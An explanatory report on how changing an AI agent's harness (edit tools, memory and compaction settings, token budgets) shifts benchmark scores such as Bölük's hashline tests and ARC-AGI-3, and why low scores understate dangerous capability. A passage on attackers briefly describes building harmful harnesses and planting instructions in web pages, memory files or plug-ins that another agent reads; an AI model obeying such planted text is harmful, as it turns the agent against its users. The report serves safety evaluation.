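# How small runtime changes to AI agents alter their capabilities, and what this means for safety evaluation

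## What can be changed in an AI agent without retraining it

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program or researching a question, by acting on files, websites or other software and responding to the results. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is ordinary software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the word "harness" by comparison with a horse's harness, which guides the animal's power. The comparison suggests that a harness adds no power of its own, and experimenters have tried to find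 out whether that is true for AI agents.

An agent's harness consists of code and text files, and a competent programmer can alter it in an afternoon. A runtime modification is any change to an agent that leaves the model's weights unchanged, such as a new prompt, an extra tool, a different memory setting or a larger allowance of text. These changes sometimes multiply an agent's measured performance and sometimes do nothing, and the effect is hard to predict. This matters for safety because AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but customers, users and occasionally attackers keep changing the agents built on those models afterwards.

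### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Before the model receives the request, the harness puts a lot of text in front of it: general instructions on how to work, a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. The prompt is all of this text followed by the user's request.

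The model first requests a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the request and the printed text to the prompt, and sends it all to the model again. Now that the prompt contains the file, the model can request an edit, which the harness carries out and reports back in the same way. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool request, such as one saying that it has added the diagram. Codex treats such a message as the end of the turn. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks the bike shed, the harness sends the model the entire history with the complaint at the end.

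The model keeps no record between these calls, so the harness has to resend any earlier content that is still relevant, and the prompt grows with every step. Each model has a context window, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. A long job can fill this window. Codex handles this with compaction. When the history passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute. In an early version of Codex, the user had to start compaction manually and the model wrote a summary; compaction now happens automatically. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) runs a similar cycle, with a separate phase after each tool result to check whether the history has grown too long.

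### What an operator can change at each step

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. It divides the harness into six parts: an interface that turns raw events into input the model can read, a manager for the prompt's contents, the control loop, an interface that turns the model's output into actions, a store for files and past states, and a layer of checks and limits. An operator can change any of these parts without changing M.

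The prompt is the easiest place to start. Codex takes its general instructions from a file the user names or, if there is none, from a text that OpenAI bundles for the particular model. Standing project notes also go into the prompt. Liu points out in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, that people who know the subject but don't program can review and change an agent's behaviour by editing such a file. For the README job, one added line might tell the agent to look through the source code before drawing anything.

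Each tool has a name, a description and a fixed format for requests. Codex's general command tool, for example, takes a command, a folder and a time limit. An operator could have the model edit files through that tool, or could add a separate editing tool with its own syntax, which the model would have to get right along with the edit. Other tools extend what the agent can reach. Web search, for example, gives it documents that appeared after the model's training. Operators can also choose how results are returned. Liu describes harnesses that shorten a very long output to a preview and save the full text to disk, where the agent can look up the parts it needs.

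Memory settings determine what information an agent retains as it works. The operator can choose when compaction starts, what the summary should contain, whether old tool results are removed first, and whether the agent keeps notes between sessions. If a summary leaves out a failed attempt, the agent may well repeat it.

Control logic is the part of the harness that determines when to call the model, what to do with its output, when to retry and when to stop. Codex stops when the model sends its first ordinary message. Another harness might run a test at that point and send any failure back to the model, start five separate attempts and keep the best, or hand part of the work to a second agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts rules on validation, recovery and stopping as part of the harness.

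Developers can also change the token budget, which is the most text the agent may read and write on one task before the harness stops it. If every step adds n tokens to the history and the harness resends the history each time, the model reads about nN(N+1)/2 tokens over N steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Developers can reduce the computation by storing and reusing the results for the repeated text, but an evaluator still has to decide whether that text counts against the budget.

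How much of this a person can change depends on where the harness runs. Codex's command-line version runs on the user's machine. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server fixes the order of the first few items in the prompt and writes one of them, the system message. The tools and instructions come from the user's side. The code is also public, so a user who can program can rewrite the loop. In a product that runs entirely on a company's servers, the user may be able to change only the request and a few settings.

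| Who | What they can usually change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own harness, the system message and limits on its servers | Ships new default instructions with an update |
| Business customer building a product on the model | Most of the harness, including tools, memory, control logic and budget | Adds a test that the agent must pass before it can finish |
| User | Requests, notes, settings and added tools; the whole harness where the code is open | Connects the agent to a private database |
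| Attacker | With access to the model, everything a customer or user can change; without it, text and files that someone else's agent reads | Hides an instruction in a web page |

The attacker's row covers both people who have access to the model and people who don't. Someone with an account, or with a stolen copy of the weights, can build a harness for a harmful purpose and keep improving it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mainly have this kind of attacker in mind. Someone without access can still plant instructions in material that another person's agent will read, alter the agent's memory files, or tamper with a plug-in. Liu lists all three among the risks of harnesses. Planted instructions mostly redirect abilities the agent already has, though a plug-in can add new ones.

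### From a test score to a release decision

A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do, and here mainly whether it has abilities that could cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company gets from such tests to a decision. OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then uses the threat model to set thresholds, which are stated in words. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets.

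OpenAI's staff can't directly test a threshold written as a sentence, so they run automated evaluations and decide in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have reached it. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior people at the company. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as trials by outside experts. It then makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A model at the High level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI has since begun to rewrite them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

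Testers must put the model in some harness to run any of these tests. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings under which a model performs best. OpenAI's policy is that testers should use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, and the best harness available at the time. Even so, they test a limited number of configurations, perhaps only one, and the company then states the result as a fact about the model. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, "with the right tools and access", a phrase that is the finding's only reference to the harness.

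### Why a low score is hard to read

Let s(M, H) be the share of test tasks that model M solves in harness H. The testers measure s(M, H₀), where H₀ is the harness they have built, but the release decision depends on the highest value of s(M, H) across all the harnesses that people are likely to build after release. If H₀ is one of those harnesses, the measured score cannot exceed that maximum, except through luck in the sampling. OpenAI accordingly treats a one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Testers cannot tell from the score alone how far below the maximum it is.

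A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. If an agent does a dangerous thing in a fair test, the model can do it in at least one configuration. But an agent that fails at the README diagram scores zero whatever the cause. The model may be unable to work out how the parts of the program fit together, but the failure could also come from the harness cutting off the end of the request, the editing tool rejecting a good edit over a misplaced space, compaction losing the name of the file, or the budget running out one step too early.

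Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of an agent evaluates the harness and the model together, and that a capable agent can score badly because of its harness, a grading bug or an ambiguous task. It recommends reading transcripts, the full records of what the agent did. Crude failures are easy to spot there, such as a request that breaks off mid-sentence. Transcripts help less when an agent runs out of budget because it checks every step too carefully, since telling it to hurry may harm its work on other tasks. When a transcript shows a clear reasoning mistake, a better prompt may or may not prevent it. If several prompts fail, that is some evidence of a real limit in the model, but the prompts may also be at fault. Some evaluators respond by requiring a safety margin between the measured capability and the danger threshold.

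### Three meanings of a higher score

Mullen and Gunderman (2026) write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that developers new to harness engineering often see an overall benchmark score move by a few percentage points and "have no idea why it changed". When a score rises after a harness change, there are at least three possible explanations, and they have different consequences for safety.

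A new harness may make an agent more reliable at something it could already do. If the agent used to complete a diagram in three attempts out of ten and now completes it in eight, it already had the ability but failed more often with the old harness. An attacker who could check the results and easily retry already had most of the benefit.

A runtime change may also make a task possible that was impossible before. An agent whose history keeps overflowing its context window might never finish searching a very large program, however often it tried, but a file of running notes might make the search possible. To distinguish this from a gain in reliability, evaluators can give the old harness many attempts and measure pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Ten attempts may be too few, because an agent with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of failing ten times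 in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and would then appear unable to do the task.

The distinction between better reliability and a new ability is blurry, because long tasks consist of short ones. Better reliability on each step can look like a new ability on the whole task. Suppose a task has twenty steps, every step must succeed, and the agent cannot repair a mistake. At 90% reliability per step, the agent finishes the task about 12% of the time. At 98%, it finishes about 67% of the time.

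The remaining possibility is that the builders have fitted the harness to the test. They may have written instructions that happen to suit its tasks, or tried fifty versions and kept the one that scored best, partly by luck. The score then overstates what the agent can do elsewhere. The lower-bound argument also fails, because it depends on the test tasks being a fair sample of the real ones. The usual check is to run the new harness on tasks its builders didn't see while working on it. If the gain disappears on those tasks, it is weak evidence about how dangerous the agent is.

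Some experiments carried out between 2023 and 2026 showed no gain from changing the harness. This result is hard to interpret, because the model may already have been doing as well as it could on those tasks with the old harness, or the experimenters may have tried the wrong changes.

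## A new file-editing tool tested on fifteen coding models

In February 2026 Can Bölük, a security researcher, rewrote the file-editing tool in oh-my-pi, a coding harness he maintains as a hobby. He tested a set of coding models with the new tool and with two older kinds of edit tool. One model fixed 6.7% of the test bugs with the worse of the old tools and 68.3% with the new one. Bölük wrote in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026) that "only the edit tool changed" and that the benchmark runs cost him about $300.

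### Three ways to write the same edit

Suppose a model has read the JavaScript function below, which should return the last item in a list. JavaScript numbers list items from zero, so the last item in a list of five is number 4, but this code uses 5.

```
function lastItem(list) {
  return list[list.length];
}
```

The model has spotted the bug and knows that the second line needs a "- 1". It now has to write a piece of text that describes the change, and the harness has to turn that text into an edit. One way is a patch, in which the model writes out the affected lines and their surroundings, with a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add:

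```
 function lastItem(list) {
-  return list[list.length];
+  return list[list.length - 1];
 }
```

Codex uses a patch format with strict rules. If the model omits the mark at the start of a line, or miscopies a line near the edit, the harness may fail to apply the patch. The most widely used patch format is the unified diff. *Diff-XYZ* (2025), a benchmark of edit formats from the software company JetBrains, points out that this format also requires the model to predict the line numbers and the length of each changed block.

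Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and most of its competitors use exact text replacement. The model gives the old text and the new text, and the harness swaps them:

```
old:   return list[list.length];
new:   return list[list.length - 1];
```

The old text has to match the file character for character. If the model gets the indentation wrong, the harness finds no match and returns an error. If the same line also appears in another function, the harness finds two matches and rejects the edit as ambiguous.

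Bölük's format, which he calls hashline, changes how the harness displays the file. Each line arrives with its number and a hash, here a code of two or three characters that the harness computes from the line's contents:

```
1:7c|function lastItem(list) {
2:b4|  return list[list.length];
3:0e|}
```

The model can then ask the harness to replace line 2:b4 with the corrected line, without copying the old one. If the line has changed in the meantime, its hash will normally be different, and the harness will reject the edit. The model can still get a tag wrong, and if it cites the tag of another line, the harness will make the bad edit without reporting an error.

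### How the scores changed

Bölük made his test from the source code of React, a popular library for building web pages. For each task, a program took a random file and planted a small bug, for example by swapping an operator, flipping a true/false value or deleting an early exit from a function. It then wrote a plain description of the problem, typically naming both the file and the function. The agent started a fresh session with tools for reading, editing and writing files, and Bölük compared its result with the original file. Each model attempted the 180 tasks three times per format, for a total of 540 attempts. The post's title gives the number of models as fifteen, but its text gives sixteen.

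Patches were the worst format for nearly every model. xAI's Grok 4 failed on 50.7% of its patches, and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 failed on 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1, a cheaper xAI model, made the jump from 6.7% to 68.3% when Bölük switched it from patches to hashline. The score of MiniMax, another Chinese model, more than doubled. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens because it stopped repeating failed edits.

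Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gain that Bölük gives a number for, scoring 78.3% with hashline, 5.0 points more than with text replacement. Text replacement is the format that most coding agents already have, whereas Grok Code Fast 1's 62-point gain was over a format it could barely use. Gemini's gain is only about twice the standard error for two samples of 540 independent attempts, and the attempts weren't fully independent because each task appeared three times.

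Some models did worse with hashline than with replacement. Bölük writes that hashline matches or beats replacement "for most" models. In the Hacker News discussion of the post, one reader counted eight models out of sixteen that did worse, while another said only the two Codex models did. The second reader also objected that Codex normally restricts its models' output so that patches are in a valid format, and that a realistic test of patches should have turned this restriction on.

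### Knowing the fix and failing to write it

Bölük argues that the models often understand the task but fail to express the answer in the form the tool requires. The Grok Code Fast 1 result is good evidence for this. Hash tags contain no hint about where a bug is or how to fix it, so the model could very probably already work out most of those fixes when it was using patches. In that case, the new tool made the agent more reliable at something the model could already do. An evaluator who tested the model only with patches would have seen a score of 6.7% and might have concluded that it couldn't fix simple bugs.

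In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) found the same kind of failure in individual tool calls while working with Pi, the harness from which Bölük developed oh-my-pi. Pi's edit tool takes pairs of old and new text and accepts no other fields. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added an invented field, such as "requireUnique", to a pair, and Pi rejected the call. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct byte for byte.

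Anthropic's older models didn't do this. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer ones in Claude Code or something close to it. Claude Code's edit tool has an optional extra field, and the program silently drops fields it doesn't recognise, so training there wouldn't penalise a model for inventing one. This is a guess, since the training process isn't public, but it fits the errors well. When Ronacher turned on a strict mode, which appears to stop the model from producing fields outside the tool's format, the failures disappeared in his runs. If he is right, a better model can work less well with a given harness, and evaluators can't assume that a tool that suited one model will suit its successor.

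Some harness developers already choose the edit format to fit the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found thirteen edit formats in the open-source agent Aider, which selects one according to the model in use. In Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026), a programmer reports that changing Aider's format setting raised the score of a model running on his own machine from 0 to 100 out of 100 on one task. A single task is little evidence of how often changing the format has such a large effect.

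### How edit errors compound

Most of Bölük's tasks need one small edit, but larger programming jobs need many, so the success rate of each edit affects their outcome much more. If a hypothetical task needs ten edits that must all succeed on the first try, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the agent completes the task with probability p¹⁰. A new tool that raises p from 90% to 99% raises task success from 35% to 90%. For a model that starts at 50%, the same nine-point gain raises task success from 0.1% to 0.5%, an increase that an evaluator with a few hundred tasks would probably miss.

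These numbers are purely illustrative, and real agents do get second tries. With up to three independent attempts at each edit, the chance of getting an edit through becomes 1 − (1 − p)³, and the picture changes completely:

| Success per attempt | Ten-edit task, no retries | Ten-edit task, up to three attempts per edit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 59% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
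| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

The better tool mostly helps the model that was already good at editing when agents can't retry. If they can, that model has almost no room to improve, while the weaker model's task success nearly doubles. But retries use up tokens, as Grok 4 Fast's repeated edits did, so an agent with a tight token budget may run out before its second or third attempt. Its results would then be closer to those in the middle column.

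Errors also tend to cluster. Ronacher couldn't reproduce the invented fields with a fresh one-line request, but when he continued one user's long session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's edit calls failed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all edits fail in 10% of sessions and all succeed in the rest. The average success rate per edit is still 90%, but the agent completes 90% of its ten-edit tasks, instead of the 35% it would complete if errors were independent. A tool that adds nine points per edit then adds only nine points per task.

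Clustering also makes retries less useful, because whatever caused the first failure is still there on the next attempt. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) reports, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Flash, working in Aider, often used up its three permitted attempts without producing a diff that Aider could apply.

This is part of why gains from a harness change are hard to forecast. A new tool that adds nine points per edit could double task scores or hardly change them, depending on the starting rate, the number of edits, the retry rules and how much the errors cluster. The gain also depends on how often the model produces the right fix, since an edit tool can't supply one.

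### A retest in three programming languages

In *Hashline vs Replace*, the programmer nwyin compared hashline with text replacement on similar planted bugs to decide whether to adopt hashline in a harness called tau. The test used three models and three programming languages, with 20 tasks per language and one attempt at each. Each cell below gives the replacement score first and the hashline score second.

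| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95%, 70% | 80%, 85% | 95%, 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90%, 85% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65%, 50% | 75%, 70% | 45%, 55% |

Replacement came out ahead in five cells and hashline in three, with one tie. Each task is worth five points, so most of the differences amount to one or two tasks. The gap was larger in Python, where the three models together solved 50 of 60 tasks with replacement and 41 with hashline, and nwyin suggests that line tags may cause more mistakes in a language where indentation carries meaning. Even the Python gap could be partly luck, because the hashline scores came from earlier runs and nwyin warns that the samples are small.

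nwyin's main explanation for the disagreement with Bölük is feedback about type errors, such as code that passes text to a function that expects a number. According to the project page for *omp*, the short name of oh-my-pi, the harness connects every file write to a language server, the kind of program that underlines mistakes in a code editor. A model that gets an edit slightly wrong can therefore learn about it and try again. tau had no such feedback.

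Bölük's harness presumably gave this feedback with all three formats, so the feedback alone can't explain why one format beat another. But it could have widened the gap. A type checker can only check edits that have been applied, so a format that gets more edits applied also gives the model more chances to correct itself. The size of hashline's advantage may therefore depend on this feedback, which Bölük never varied.

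The failed edits in nwyin's logs also complicate the exact-copying explanation. tau's feature for tolerating small spacing differences was never used, and only one of 20 failed replacements involved a stray space. In about eight, the model had copied line numbers into the old text, which is an interface failure of the kind Bölük describes. In the other eleven or so, the model had invented the old text. A model that misremembers the code that badly may not have known the right fix either, so these failures could reflect the model's own limits.

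nwyin concludes that the choice of edit format is no longer the bottleneck for current models, because the gaps between models were much larger than the gaps between formats. That is fair as a comparison of hashline with replacement, and Bölük's advice to prefer hashline looks weak outside his own harness. But nwyin didn't test patches, which were behind the largest gain, or any of the Grok models. The retest leaves standing Bölük's more important finding, that a model can lose most of its score to a format it writes badly.

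A larger experiment at Amazon found the same uneven pattern. In *CODESTRUCT*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave six models new reading and editing tools that let them refer to a function by name instead of copying its text. They kept the prompts the same and tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 40.4% of the tasks with the new tools, up from 19.6%, and the number of tasks on which it produced no patch fell from 233 to 36. The other five models' scores changed by between −0.2 and +5.0 points. Two small Qwen models made far fewer failed edits with the new tools but solved hardly any more tasks, which suggests that something other than editing was limiting them.

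The effect of combining tools also couldn't be predicted by adding up their separate gains. GPT-5-mini gained 1.6 points from the two new tools together, but when Kim and colleagues removed the reading tool and kept the editing tool, it lost 5.2 points and ended up below its starting score. Evaluators can look for this kind of problem with little effort, since a harness can log every edit it rejects. But the number of rejections doesn't reliably show how much a better tool would improve a model's score. GPT-5-nano's failed edits rose by 20% while its score doubled, because it now found the right place in the code and kept trying where it had previously given up.

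## Two memory settings and the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games

Memory settings determine what text a model sees when it decides what to do, whereas an edit tool matters after it has decided. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders changed two memory settings for the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on a set of puzzle games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

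### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems, built the games for its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

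The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets the baseline, *h*, as the number of actions a fairly good human needs on first seeing the level. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes without losing points. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

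ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private games for its competition. Outside researchers can use only the public set, as *Schema* (2026) notes. Scores on different sets aren't interchangeable. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games, so 13.3% is the right baseline. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's two scores, but its current testing policy describes them as harder.

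### What the model can see at move 90

Models like Sol write out private reasoning to work through a problem before they answer. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. It kept the moves and the model's short visible replies, but began dropping the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise the older history instead of dropping it.

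Suppose that on move 12 of a game the model steps on a cross, sees a gate turn, and works out that crosses turn gates. On move 89 it plans a route that uses a second cross. Each grid has 4,096 cells and takes up at least one character per cell, so the official harness has room for at most 42 grids. By move 90 the harness has dropped everything before about move 49, including move 12.

| Settings | The rule from move 12 | The plan from move 89 |
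|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Lost, unless the model has kept copying it into its replies | Lost, except for what the model put in its reply |
| Reasoning kept, oldest messages dropped | Lost, unless later reasoning or replies repeat it | Visible |
| Reasoning kept, with compaction | Visible if the summary includes it | Visible, or in the summary if compaction has just happened |

A model that has lost the rule must rediscover it or play without it. If a human needs 20 actions for the level and the model uses 20 extra actions to experiment with crosses again, its score for the level falls from 100% to 25%. The model also has to reinterpret the game before every move, which explains why Sol produced so much more text with the official harness and still did worse.

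In one of the games, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's settings. That looks more like a new ability than better reliability, though many attempts with the old harness might have produced an occasional success. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the 25-point gain.

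Reading transcripts didn't immediately reveal the problem. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of two earlier models, including their reasoning, and prompted OpenAI to look at Sol's attempts. Bigio and Sanders write that Sol, too, at first "didn't appear too bright", spending a long time on each action and making little progress. They attributed much of the confusion to the settings only after they looked at what the harness was removing.

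### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which sets how much private reasoning the model does. It reported these results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

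| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

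How much the memory features helped depended heavily on reasoning effort, and vice versa. Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter harness. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a score of 98% leaves almost no room to improve. On harder games, reasoning effort might matter in both harnesses.

The strangest result is that Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no private reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain it. With private reasoning switched off, the model may have worked things out in its visible replies, which the harness carried forward. At the low setting, it may have done some of this work in private reasoning, which the harness discarded. Comparing the notes in the replays of the two runs could test this. Chance may also have contributed, because ARC Prize runs each configuration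 only once. But the gap is nearly 18 points, and its standard error would be about 8 points even if every game had scored either 0% or 100%, the most variation possible.

An evaluator who compared only "none" and "low" in the Standard harness might conclude that reasoning makes Astra worse. One who tried every reasoning level there would choose max and report 62.7%, 34 points below Astra's score with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize had to vary both settings together to find the best combination, and its twelve runs cost about $359,000 at list prices. The Standard runs cost more. Across the public and semi-private sets, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved at the same reasoning level in both harnesses.

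OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score. Several news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. By this calculation, the new model added about 55 points and the new harness another 37, though the split could be different if the harness were changed first.

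Astra's large gain in the Standard harness may be partly due to its notes. ARC Prize found that the model recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation, in which "retract10 to2" stood for a step in a plan. Discarding a model's reasoning does less harm if the model writes better notes, so a bad memory setting can hurt some models more than others.

### Scores from other models and harnesses

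*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the Provider Adapter harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the first and 97.5% in the second. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games for its verified scores, so all four scores come from the same set of games.

The scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 are harder to compare. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16%, from a single reasoning level because time was short. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect result for the same model, but on 25 games, which is the size of the public set. The Strands team also gave the model tools for searching files and running its own programs, and it wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Their harness writes every board and move to a log.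 In the published code, each round of planning starts with a fresh agent, which searches the log for what it needs.

The 70-point difference therefore combines the effects of different games, new tools and a new kind of memory. The change of games probably explains little of it, since Sol's scores on the two sets differed by less than 6 points. The tools may explain much more, because a model that can run code can write a simulation of the game and search it for a winning sequence of moves. This is a different kind of help from remembering what happened earlier.

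Sol's scores are easier to compare, because three of them come from the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% with this harness. That score is somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher reasoning level and kept the better result.

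| Model | Standard harness | Other harness | Same games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3%, OpenAI's two settings | Yes, public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 95.35%, Schema | Yes, public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9%, Provider Adapter | Yes, semi-private |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100%, Provider Adapter | Yes, semi-private |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95%, Strands | No, semi-private and then public |

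### The dispute over the right harness

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for. If someone writes a clever harness for these games, the score partly measures that person's cleverness. Before launch, the foundation tested this concern by hiring researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then running the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and that only a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies.

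OpenAI replies that a minimal harness isn't neutral. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and Codex provide it, so a harness that removes it tests the model in conditions few customers will use. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, and it advises developers to use its own newer programming interface. But the argument doesn't depend on the company's motives, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support it.

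ARC Prize partly accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score. The choice can change which model scores higher. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

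Chollet's distinction makes sense for a benchmark of general intelligence, but it is less useful for safety, because an attacker may put a lot of skill into a harness. The human ingenuity that ARC Prize tries to exclude is then part of the threat. Evaluators still need to exclude harnesses that contain the answers. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so its score is not evidence about any model.

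For an evaluator, Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is a lower bound. It shows that the model can solve many unfamiliar games even when it has to write its own memory. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what an ordinary customer has on the day of release, since OpenAI's interface includes the necessary features, but it is also only a lower bound. If these games measured something dangerous and the threshold were 50% on the public set, Sol would have stayed below it with the official harness and with OpenAI's recommended settings, but crossed it with Schema. However, Sol might score lower with Schema on new games, because the Schema team could study the public ones.

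### Coding with a narrow and a wide context window

Better memory management doesn't always help. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested two versions of a coding harness called Yuj on 169 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, mainly with the open-weight model Qwen3.6. The ordinary version kept the whole history and stopped when the history filled the context window. Once the prompt reached half the window, the other version cut all but the four newest tool results down to their beginning and end, so in one run the model saw only 512 characters of a 26,684-character result. It also warned the model when the model was repeating itself and prevented a few common problems with commands.

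With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the new version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. The number rose from 76 to 87 with 43,008 tokens and fell from 102 to 101 with 262,144 tokens. The 95% interval for the difference in the widest window runs from −5.9 to +4.7 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Three other models also improved with the narrow window, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

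Qwen3.6 solved 59 fewer tasks with the narrowest context window than with the widest, and the new harness recovered 29 of them. Memory doesn't explain the whole recovery, because the ordinary harness stopped work when the window filled, while the new one could continue and took about twice as many steps in total. Lewis also changed the shortening rule, the warnings and the command fixes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

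The two cases are consistent if what matters is whether the agent loses information it can't easily get back. In the widest window, fewer than 1% of Lewis's runs reached the limit, so there was little lost information to recover. A coding agent that loses the text of a file can usually open the file again, but an agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game can't see an old board again without playing more moves, which lower its score. The official harness also discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so a larger window alone wouldn't have restored it.

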